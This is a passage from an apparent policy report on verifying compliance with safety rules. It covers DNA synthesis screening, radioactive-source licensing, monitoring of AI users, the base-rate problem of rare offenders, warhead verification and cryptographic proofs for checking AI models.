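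Inspectors could apply compute accounting and re-runs to models in use, but only if the use is large-scale. Someone who already has a dangerous model may need only a few dozen chips to run it, a number that would fall within the measurement error in a data centre with 10,000 chips.

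## Screening buyers and users, and the problem of rare offenders

Inspectors who watch buildings cannot find items as small as a few dozen chips or a tube of DNA in the post. Some safety rules therefore apply at the point of sale, where the seller checks who the customer is and whether the purchase makes sense. Banks have done this for decades and call it "know your customer". These checks cover every customer, although almost none of them has broken a rule.

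### An order for synthetic DNA

Researchers who need a gene often order it instead of extracting it from an organism. They send a supplier the sequence, a string of letters that stand for DNA's building blocks (nucleotides), and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this step as the key choke point for biological weapons, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. However, *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that legitimate research often requires sequences derived from dangerous pathogens.

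A supplier of synthetic nucleic acids starts by checking the buyer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares American, British, industry and international standards from 2024, all four of which call for an identity check on every customer. IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, has turned these standards into forms on which a new customer gives a name, contact details, a delivery address and an institution. The supplier looks for the name on government watchlists and checks that the other details are consistent with each other.

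Software then compares the sequence with databases of known genes. Under the American rules of 2024, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises, a stretch of DNA was a "sequence of concern" if its closest match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists. The rules exempted any stretch also found in an unregulated organism. Related organisms share many genes, so without this exemption the software would flag a lot of harmless DNA. *SynNA Guidance 2023*, from the US health department (HHS), recommends that screening eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from.

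Some programs also grade the matches. UltraSEQ sorts them into five levels of risk, and SecureDNA, which uses cryptography to keep orders private, gives a higher rating to organisms known to have pandemic potential. The levels differ between programs, so a supplier still needs an expert to decide what a match means.

A supplier can still ship an order that matches, but it first asks the customer for more evidence, such as official identification, publications, permits and a description of the planned work. The most useful item is a signature from whoever oversees biosafety at the customer's institution, because the supplier then doesn't have to judge the research itself. If the answers are unconvincing, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

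Screening customers is laborious, and many of the warning signs are weak. Customers often describe their project only as "research purposes". Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, which would look suspicious in Boston. Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, so nobody there can sign an approval form. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking customers who buy gene-length DNA and calls cost a major barrier to wider screening.

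Tests of suppliers and of screening software have also found that some hazardous orders get through.

### What the rules require in 2026

The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, sets out the policy's main terms. Anyone who spends federal life-science money on synthetic DNA or RNA will have to buy it from an approved supplier. The supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

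Under the 2024 rules, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The main change in the new policy is that NIST will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Except for limited offline use, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

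The federal screening requirement does not bind people who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they compete on price with suppliers that screen. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

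If an American law covered every supplier, most large foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. China has no national screening rule, though its biggest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry's voluntary scheme and say they follow it.

Britain has only voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is meant for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Ministers are considering a law that would make screening compulsory and require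 reports of suspicious orders, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026.

The European Union's rules are still a draft. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of listed products to verify that each customer has a legitimate need and a peaceful purpose. It would also ban sales to the general public and require sellers to report suspicious transactions and keep records of them for three years. Mehta and Hopkins put the maximum fine at 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue and expect adoption in 2027. In June 2026 health ministers held only a first debate on the draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The EESC (2026), an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, would go further and license the end users, as governments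 do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

### Licences for radioactive sources

Licensing buyers is already normal for radioactive sources. Hospitals use these sources to treat cancer and construction firms use them in gauges, but somebody could combine one with explosives to contaminate part of a city. The IAEA ranks sources in five categories, with Category 1 the most dangerous. In the United States, a buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state agency. Sellers of Category 1 and 2 material have to confirm the licence with the regulator, but for Category 3 they can rely on a copy the buyer supplies.

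The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested this system with fake companies. In 2007 its investigators reported that they had obtained a genuine licence within 28 days, without anyone visiting the company's supposed premises, and had then altered it to remove the limit on how much they could buy. In a second round, published in 2016, they got a licence in one of three attempts. In 2022 they reported that they had forged a licence. Two sellers accepted it and shipped Category 3 material, which the investigators turned away on delivery.

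The tests were too few to estimate a failure rate, but they showed much the same weakness over 15 years. Sellers did not compare the buyer's document with the regulator's records. The auditors recommended that the regulator immediately require this comparison for Category 3, and the regulator began work on a new rule. Unlike most screening problems, this one is cheap to fix, because an official list of licensed buyers already exists.

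### AI companies and their users

AI companies usually know much less about a customer than a seller of radioactive material does, but they can see everything the customer asks. Software scans conversations and blocks some requests. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters for questions about weapons had stopped more than 95 per cent of 10,000 test prompts written to get round its model's safeguards. The filters also blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. At that rate, filters on a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, would wrongly block about 9.5 million of them.

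A wrong report to the police can do far more harm than a wrong refusal, because it can bring armed officers to somebody's door. Companies therefore have people review the serious cases. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user who is planning to harm others, trained staff read the conversation and can ban the account. They may inform the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, OpenAI did not report users to the police if they threatened only themselves, to protect their privacy.

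In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent content. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided the case did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. It also found the killer had opened a second account after the ban.

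The right decision is easier to see now than it was for the reviewers, who had to pick this account out from those of many other people who wrote about violence and never hurt anyone. Looser criteria will catch more future killers but also send the police to more people who would never hurt anyone.

Some proposals would apply bank-style identity checks to people who rent computing power. Ansari points out that customers who rent enough chips to train a large model are few and easy to identify, while those who only query a model send huge numbers of small requests, often automatically. One person can also spread requests over several accounts. Ansari thinks monitoring users works only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially skilled. It doesn't cover people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

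### A thousand false alarms for each plotter

All these checks are meant to find people who are extremely rare. Suppose one person in a million is plotting an attack, and a test catches 99 per cent of plotters but also flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million people, the test will almost certainly catch the one plotter, but it will also flag about 1,000 others. A flagged person therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of being a plotter.

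In general, if *b* is the share of plotters in the group, *s* the share of plotters that the test catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags,

false alarms per true alarm = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*s* × *b*).

With the figures above, the ratio is 1,010. A test that caught every plotter would lower it only to 1,000, so raising *s* helps little. To change the ratio much, the screeners have to reduce *f* or find a group in which *b* is larger.

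Take a country of 300 million people with 300 plotters:

| Who takes the test | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one test | 297 | 300,000 | 1,010 |
| One million people, including all the plotters | 297 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| One million people, including half the plotters | 149 | 1,000 | 6.7 |
| Everyone, two independent tests | 294 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Everyone, two tests that often make the same mistakes | 294 | 30,000 | 102 |

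If an investigator needs ten hours to clear each false alarm, testing everyone once creates 3 million hours of work, enough to occupy about 1,700 people full time for a year. Testing only the right million people creates enough work for six. But if the wrong group is chosen, some plotters never take the test, as with the 150 in the third row.

A second test helps most when its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. In the last row, the second test wrongly flags 10 per cent of the innocent people whom the first one flagged, instead of 0.1 per cent. For example, a vaccine researcher might, for the same innocent reason, set off one alarm by ordering virus genes and another by asking an AI model about the same virus.

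DNA screening copes well with the rarity of offenders. It applies only to people who order DNA, the sequence check flags a smaller group of orders, and the check on the customer's work then adds a different kind of evidence. The same design is weak against insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A check on his employer and research record would have cleared him.

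The 99 per cent in the example is also optimistic, because too few plotters are known to measure how well a test catches them. Even if a test caught all ten plotters in a trial, its true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. NIST can measure whether software recognises hazardous DNA, because its testers know the right answers, but this does not measure the share of plotters the system stops.

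### What mass screening has found

The best-documented case of bulk collection is the American programme that gathered records of nearly all domestic telephone calls after 2001. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what was said. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members had access to classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

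Analysts in the programme started from a suspect's number and looked at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those, rather than scoring every citizen as the test in the example does. But if each person calls 100 others, these three steps lead to as many as a million people, nearly all of them irrelevant.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one that left the records with the telephone companies. The board later reported that the replacement cost about $100 million over four years and twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. One of the two leads resulted in an investigation.

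The board was much more positive about a separate programme that intercepts the communications of chosen foreigners abroad. In July 2014 it reported about 30 cases in which the government had first learned of a terrorist or plot through that programme. The comparison is imperfect because this programme also collected the content of messages. But the result fits the arithmetic of rare offenders, since the government was monitoring about 90,000 targets in 2013, each picked for a reason, rather than a whole population.

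Banks have screened customers the longest. They verify identities, use software to look for unusual payments, and report suspicious ones to the government. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement. If that share held across all 19 banks, investigators followed up about one alert in 625. The banks have an interest in showing that the system is wasteful, and the figure excludes searches of the reports by investigators who didn't contact the bank.

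The sums recovered are also small. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that governments worldwide recover about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money a year, or 0.1 per cent. Businesses spend about $300 billion a year on compliance, which is $100 for each dollar recovered. The percentage is very rough because nobody knows the true amount of criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, arrived at a higher figure for Europe, with about 1.1 per cent confiscated between 2010 and 2014.

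### Deterrence and leads

Defenders of screening reply that counting caught plotters and recovered money is the wrong way to measure its value, because screening also discourages people from trying and helps investigators once they have a suspect. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed in June, calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders, partly because it says people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know the order can be traced. The argument is plausible, but the letter offers no evidence for it, and deterrence is hard to measure because an attack that nobody attempts leaves no record.

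There is better evidence that banks' reports give investigators leads. In a Government Accountability Office survey of six federal law-enforcement agencies, more than 72 per cent of staff said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey did not establish how many of those investigations would have failed without them.

In February 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina helped stop a bomb plot by reporting a suspicious order to the FBI. Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, had ordered a chemical that can be used to make explosives. A freight company also alerted the police. Agents found that he had been researching targets, including the Dallas home of former President George W. Bush, and he later received a life sentence. One case can't show how often such reports stop attacks, but it does show that a seller can notice something the authorities have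 missed.

Studies of deterrence in other fields suggest that offenders often respond to controls by switching methods. The economists Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that after Colombia tightened its money-laundering controls in 2008, bank deposits fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. The controls evidently discouraged traffickers from using banks, which made their business less convenient, but the fall in deposits doesn't show that they sold less cocaine.

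The American experience with cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, separates the two effects more clearly. Many states required pharmacies to record buyers' identities in an electronic system that blocked excessive purchases. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that these systems helped the police find illegal laboratories but had not reduced the number of laboratory incidents, because methamphetamine makers found ways round the limits. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead, and incidents there fell. Some of Oregon's decline may have had other causes, but the result still favours licensing buyers of hazardous DNA, as the EESC proposes, over mainly recording their identities.

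Deterrence also depends on what a plotter knows about the sellers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise hazardous sequences in realistic tests. They also want suppliers and governments to limit what they disclose so that a malicious buyer cannot tell which companies are lax. If nine suppliers in ten would catch and report a hazardous order, a plotter who chooses one at random has a 90 per cent chance of being reported at the first attempt, but a plotter who knows which supplier would not can order from it without being reported.

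## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Managed access lets the host of an inspection cover sensitive things unrelated to the rule. It doesn't help when the secret is the object the inspector has to check, such as a nuclear warhead, a drug company's DNA order or the weights of an AI model.

Weapons laboratories have worked on verifying warheads since the 1990s. Past treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without learning how a warhead works. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that the object in a container is a warhead, without seeing a design that could help somebody build a better bomb. As Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with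 another state.

### Two parties who distrust the same instrument

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes two requirements for the measuring instrument. Certification must assure the host that the instrument gives away no secrets, and authentication must assure the inspector that the result is a genuine measurement of the object.

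The inspector must be able to trust the instrument's result, and the host must be sure that the instrument won't reveal the secret. Either demand is fairly easy to meet alone, but they conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. The host could use that last examination to rig the instrument to approve anything, and the inspector could use it to add a hidden memory that records the secret.

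MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the instrument together, using only parts that both fully understand, and build several copies. The host checks all of them. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes at least one other home to dismantle.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector picks one at random to measure with and another to take home and dismantle. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector will find out. The host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance (5/10 × 5/9) that the inspector measures with a rigged copy and dismantles a clean one. If the inspector takes three home, the host's best chance falls to 13 per cent. These figures assume that dismantling always exposes a rigged copy, and that nobody tampers with the copy chosen for measuring before the measurement.

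### A barrier that answers yes or no

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that measures the warhead in detail but displays only whether it passed. If the rule requires at least 2 kg of plutonium and the system measures 3.7 kg, the inspector sees a green light but not the figure.

American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings visible, to show that the system worked. Then they closed the barrier and measured a component of a nuclear weapon. Finally, the Russians chose one of the two samples, and the Americans measured it again to show that the system gave consistent answers with the barrier closed.

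A test of this sort checks a few agreed properties, or attributes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly what it can get away with. With a threshold of 2 kg, it could remove 1.7 kg from the warhead above and still pass. The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a warhead that the inspectors believe is genuine, for example because they picked it at random from the missiles on duty. This comparison is harder to fool but needs much more detailed measurements, so a leak would do more damage.

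The inspector has to trust the electronics behind the information barrier. A modern chip has millions of parts too small for an X-ray to show, and nobody can prove that they are all free of hidden functions. Some researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supply the program that runs on it.

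Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no computer. It has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each about a centimetre across, so that either side can X-ray them or break them open. Only 15 carry the raw signal. The apparatus sends neutrons through the object and counts those that arrive within two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons in one window and few in the other, so the ratio of the two counts depends on how much of it is in the beam. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness, also in the beam, keeps the inspector from using the ratio to calculate the amount in the warhead.

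The ratio was 0.37 for a plate of highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors, which would almost never occur by chance. But the test used flat plates and included neither plutonium nor a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The two sides would still have to check the detector, its power supply and the origin of every part.

### A comparison that never records the secret

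*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this protocol, the statement is that two objects are identical.

A neutron beam passes through the object and makes an image on a set of detectors behind it, much as in a medical X-ray. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they contain no electronics to tamper with. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to just enough neutrons that a genuine warhead would bring its count up to an agreed total.

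Say the agreed total is 100 bubbles, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in its way:

| Detector | Secret preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 75 | 115 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

The inspector counts the bubbles only after the exposure. A genuine warhead produces a count of 100 at every detector, which the inspector knew in advance, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design. The fake lets too many neutrons through at the second detector, so the count there is above 100.

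Longer exposures make small differences detectable. Counts vary by chance, typically by the square root of the total. With an expected total of 100, the usual variation is 10, and a count of 115 or more would occur by chance about one time in 13. With an expected total of 10,000, the usual variation is only 100, so a fake that raised the count by 15%, to 11,500, would stand out clearly.

Random variation in the count could also reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 70 bubbles in the first detector, only the other 30 would vary by chance, and the count would usually vary by about 5 instead of 10. An inspector who checked many identical warheads could infer the 30 from that smaller variation. The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, so that it has its own random variation. The sum then varies just as a plain count of 100 would, however the total is split between the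 preload and the measurement.

A dishonest host could instead match the preload to the fake. With preloads of 70, 25 and 55, the fake would give 100 everywhere. To prevent this, the host has to supply two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the template and which on the object under test. If the host matches one set to the fake and the other to the template, there is an even chance that the inspector swaps them, and then neither object gives 100 everywhere. Running the procedure five times with fresh detectors cuts the chance of the fake going undetected to 1 in 32.

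Testing more objects in a single round makes cheating more likely to be caught. Suppose the host presents nine fakes along with the template. It then has a 10 per cent chance of guessing which of ten detector sets the inspector will use on the template. If a mismatch also goes unnoticed 10 per cent of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. This calculation is from Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*.

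An honest mistake could still expose a secret. If somebody places a genuine warhead slightly off centre, the totals are no longer all 100, and the differences reveal part of its outline. In slides titled *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them only if they show nothing sensitive. The inspector compares the released detectors with the developed photographs to check that the host has not altered them.

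### What the experiments showed

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea using steel and aluminium cubes under a metal hood in place of a warhead. They used seven bubble detectors with a total count of about 1,200. When the pattern of cubes matched the template, the counts varied around the total as expected by chance. The method clearly detected three of four fakes. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that would occur by chance 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors would need a longer exposure or a repeat test.

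A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a filter instead of the detectors to protect the secret information. The host adds a filter of undisclosed composition, and the inspector measures the object and the filter together. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the inspector can work out only an upper limit on what the object contains, and a filter with 1–2 kg of plutonium makes that limit too high to be useful.

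Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories argues that both designs bring back a kind of information barrier, because the host has to hide the preloads or the filter from the inspector. His group's device contains no secrets. Marleau (2025) describes it in a report on the project called *COGNIZANT*. A rotating mask surrounds a detector, and the two objects sit on opposite sides. One half of the mask has openings wherever the other half is solid. As the mask turns, whenever it blocks radiation from part of one object, it lets through radiation from the same part of the other, so identical objects produce a steady count.

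In August 2025, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues measured two warhead-like assemblies, without explosives or electrical parts, at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. They used the data to demonstrate both a match and a mismatch, with neutrons and with gamma rays. Measuring such assemblies is much closer to a real inspection than measuring metal cubes. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025) reports twenty earlier laboratory trials in which the alarm rates for mismatched objects agreed with the group's model.

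The count fluctuates slightly even for identical objects, because the detector is wide and the edges of the mask cross it gradually. Marleau warns that somebody who kept the data from many measurements could learn something about the design from these fluctuations. In the proposed procedure, inspectors therefore see only whether the count went above or below the agreed limits.

### Screening DNA without reading it

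A DNA supplier that sends orders to an outside screening service exposes its customers' trade secrets. The service must also keep its list of dangerous sequences secret, because the complete list would tell an attacker what to make and how to avoid detection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe SecureDNA's solution in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

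The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and the hazard list consists of similar pieces. Exchanging plain hashes of the pieces would reveal matches but protect neither side, because anybody can hash every known gene and look up the results. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into each hash, and a separate key server holds the key.

The supplier has to get its pieces hashed without showing them to the key server. Ordinary arithmetic gives the idea. Say a piece corresponds to the number 7 and the secret key is 2:

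1. The supplier picks a random number, 3, and sends the key server 7³ = 343.
2. The key server raises this to the power of its key and returns 343² = 117,649.
3. The supplier takes the cube root, which is 49, or 7².

The supplier now has its piece combined with the key, without having sent the 7 or received the 2. Numbers this small would be easy to guess, but real systems use arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse. The supplier then sends the result to the database, which compares it with hazards hashed under the same key.

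Anyone who stole the key could decode everything, so SecureDNA splits it into shares held by several servers. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the hashing together, but no single server holds the key. The servers replace their shares regularly, so an attacker would have to break into three of them between replacements.

The screening reveals nothing about the orders to the key servers. It shows the database an order's length, whether parts of it also appear in other orders, and which hashed hazards it matches. The supplier finds out whether the order matches a hazard, which it has to know to refuse the order. The supplier also gets a signed certificate of how many pieces it submitted and which version of the hazard list the database used. The certificate doesn't show that the supplier made the sequence it submitted, and no cryptography can stop a supplier from skipping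 the check.

The developers tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that American, European and Chinese suppliers had made for customers. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the genes. Every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so the developers count none of the refusals as random false alarms. But the customers were presumably legitimate researchers, so many of the refusals would still have been false positives from the customer's point of view. The system therefore lets authorised laboratories present an exemption.

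### Running a test inside a sealed chip

An AI company can keep its model private during an inspection by running the inspector's test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what is inside. The chip signs a hash of the program it is running, so the inspector can confirm that the program is the agreed test. The company loads its model, and the inspector receives the score but not the model's weights. The industry calls this confidential computing.

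The slowdown from confidential computing depends on the hardware. Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, measured slowdowns of less than 10 per cent for typical queries on one H100 in 2024. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that training on many H100s is substantially slower because the chips have to encrypt data on the way in and out. Nvidia's newer B200 supports protection across both the GPU and the main processor, but the A100 has none.

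Ge and colleagues wanted a way to prove that a company had followed a rule about protecting personal data during training. Running all the training in the protected part of an ordinary processor took 8 to 9.2 times as long. Letting unprotected GPUs do the heavy computation, while the protected processor recomputed a random sample, added only 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the training time. The company can still cheat on a few steps, but this gained it little in their tests.

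Confidential computing is only as secure as the chip it runs on. The inspected party holds that chip, and a company from a rival state may have designed it. Harack and colleagues suggest running the private checks in a separate data centre, possibly on neutral ground, where both sides have examined the hardware. Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave traces, as it does with IAEA seals. Such traces would expose a cheat afterwards, but they would not get back a model that somebody had already copied.

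### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the company's hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof for each answer, showing that the answer came from the committed model. The checker can verify the proof without seeing the weights or having access to the chip.

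These proofs used to be far too slow for large models, but they have quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. This is practical for an inspector checking a sample of answers, but a company would be unlikely to do it for every customer.

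Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, so Sable is not zero-knowledge. After about 20,000 proofs, a checker could reconstruct a private model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights. It works on a model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. One commitment supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design that has no such limit and hides the weights with fresh random numbers in every proof.

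Both Sable and FlashProve have to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model produced the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. A company would have to serve this version to its customers for the proofs to apply to what they receive.

Training is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs up to 130.6 seconds to prove the calculations for 512 tokens with a model of 13 billion weights. At that speed, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover a training run of 10 trillion tokens, so the method suits spot checks. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept a weaker guarantee to reduce the computation the checks need. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and re-runs a few randomly chosen steps.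 The fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and assumes that the trainer cannot forge its output, although a state might well be able to.

| Method | Extra cost | What still gets out | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Under 10% for typical queries on one H100, more for training | The program's hash, the result, and possibly clues from timing and power use | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering |
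| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Whether the trainer used undeclared data | A program the trainer can't forge |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the original computation | The weights, after about 20,000 proofs | Cryptography |
| FlashProve | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | Nothing about the weights, up to a set number of proofs | Cryptography |

### Structured transparency

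The warhead, DNA and AI methods share a design idea that Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues named structured transparency in 2020. The usual choice is between handing over data and withholding it. Structured transparency instead arranges the flow of information so that each party learns only what a stated purpose requires. It has five components, all of which appear in the warhead comparison:

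- **Input privacy** means that nobody sees the data that goes into the check. The inspector never sees the preloads or the plain image of the warhead.
- **Output privacy** means that nobody can work back from the result to the data. A total of 100 is the same for every genuine design.
- **Input verification** means that the data is real. The inspector picks the template from missiles on duty and tests some of the detectors.
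- **Output verification** means that the result comes from the agreed procedure. The random choice of detectors exposes a host who has prepared the wrong preloads.
- **Flow governance** settles who may change the procedure or run it again. A treaty would fix the exposure, the total and the number of repeats, and neither side could change them alone.

Leaving out one component can make the others useless. If the template is a fake, a whole stockpile of identical fakes will pass the comparison, even though the comparison reveals no secrets.

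### What the methods still depend on

A company can prove by mathematics alone that its declared model produced a certain answer, but the proof does not rule out a second model running on other chips. The inspector still needs meters, network taps or a count of the chips to establish that nothing else ran, and both sides have to trust those devices.

The methods also check only what the parties agreed to check. Baker and colleagues note that checking a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a test, is separate from knowing whether the rule makes anyone safer. SecureDNA has a similar difficulty. Scientists can add an entry for a newly discovered threat that nobody else can read, but this secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to notice an entry that shouldn't be there.

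An inspector who learns only whether an object passed a narrow test also cannot discover anything else by accident, such as secret enrichment work like Iraq's at Tuwaitha. These methods are therefore best for confirming a declaration about a known object, and inspectors still need other ways to look for undeclared ones.

An inspector can learn a protected secret by asking repeated questions. Suppose an information barrier reveals only whether a warhead contains more plutonium than a threshold, but the inspector may choose the threshold each time. If the mass is between 0 and 8 kg, the inspector asks about 4 kg, then 2 or 6 kg depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so after ten the inspector knows the mass to within 8 grams. Similarly, an inspector who can ask a private AI model unlimited questions can use the answers to train a copy.

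The parties therefore have to limit the number and kind of questions beforehand. Kowitt and colleagues propose that the treaty fix the time windows and the length of each measurement. SecureDNA's key servers hash only as many pieces as suppliers could plausibly need, so that nobody can reconstruct the hazard list by submitting every possible sequence. The limit is harder to set for an AI model, because inspectors may need thousands of questions to find a dangerous ability, and each answer reveals a little more about the model.

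## When inspection data served other ends

Most inspectors still collect photographs, inventories, recordings and interview notes that anyone who gets hold of them can read. The inspected party's main protection is purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. Critics use the term function creep when people gradually extend a monitoring system beyond its original uses. Sometimes a government changes the rule by law, and sometimes its staff break it. In Iraq in the 1990s, American agencies reportedly hid their own listening equipment inside that of the UN inspectors.

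### Why inspectors in Iraq turned to intelligence agencies

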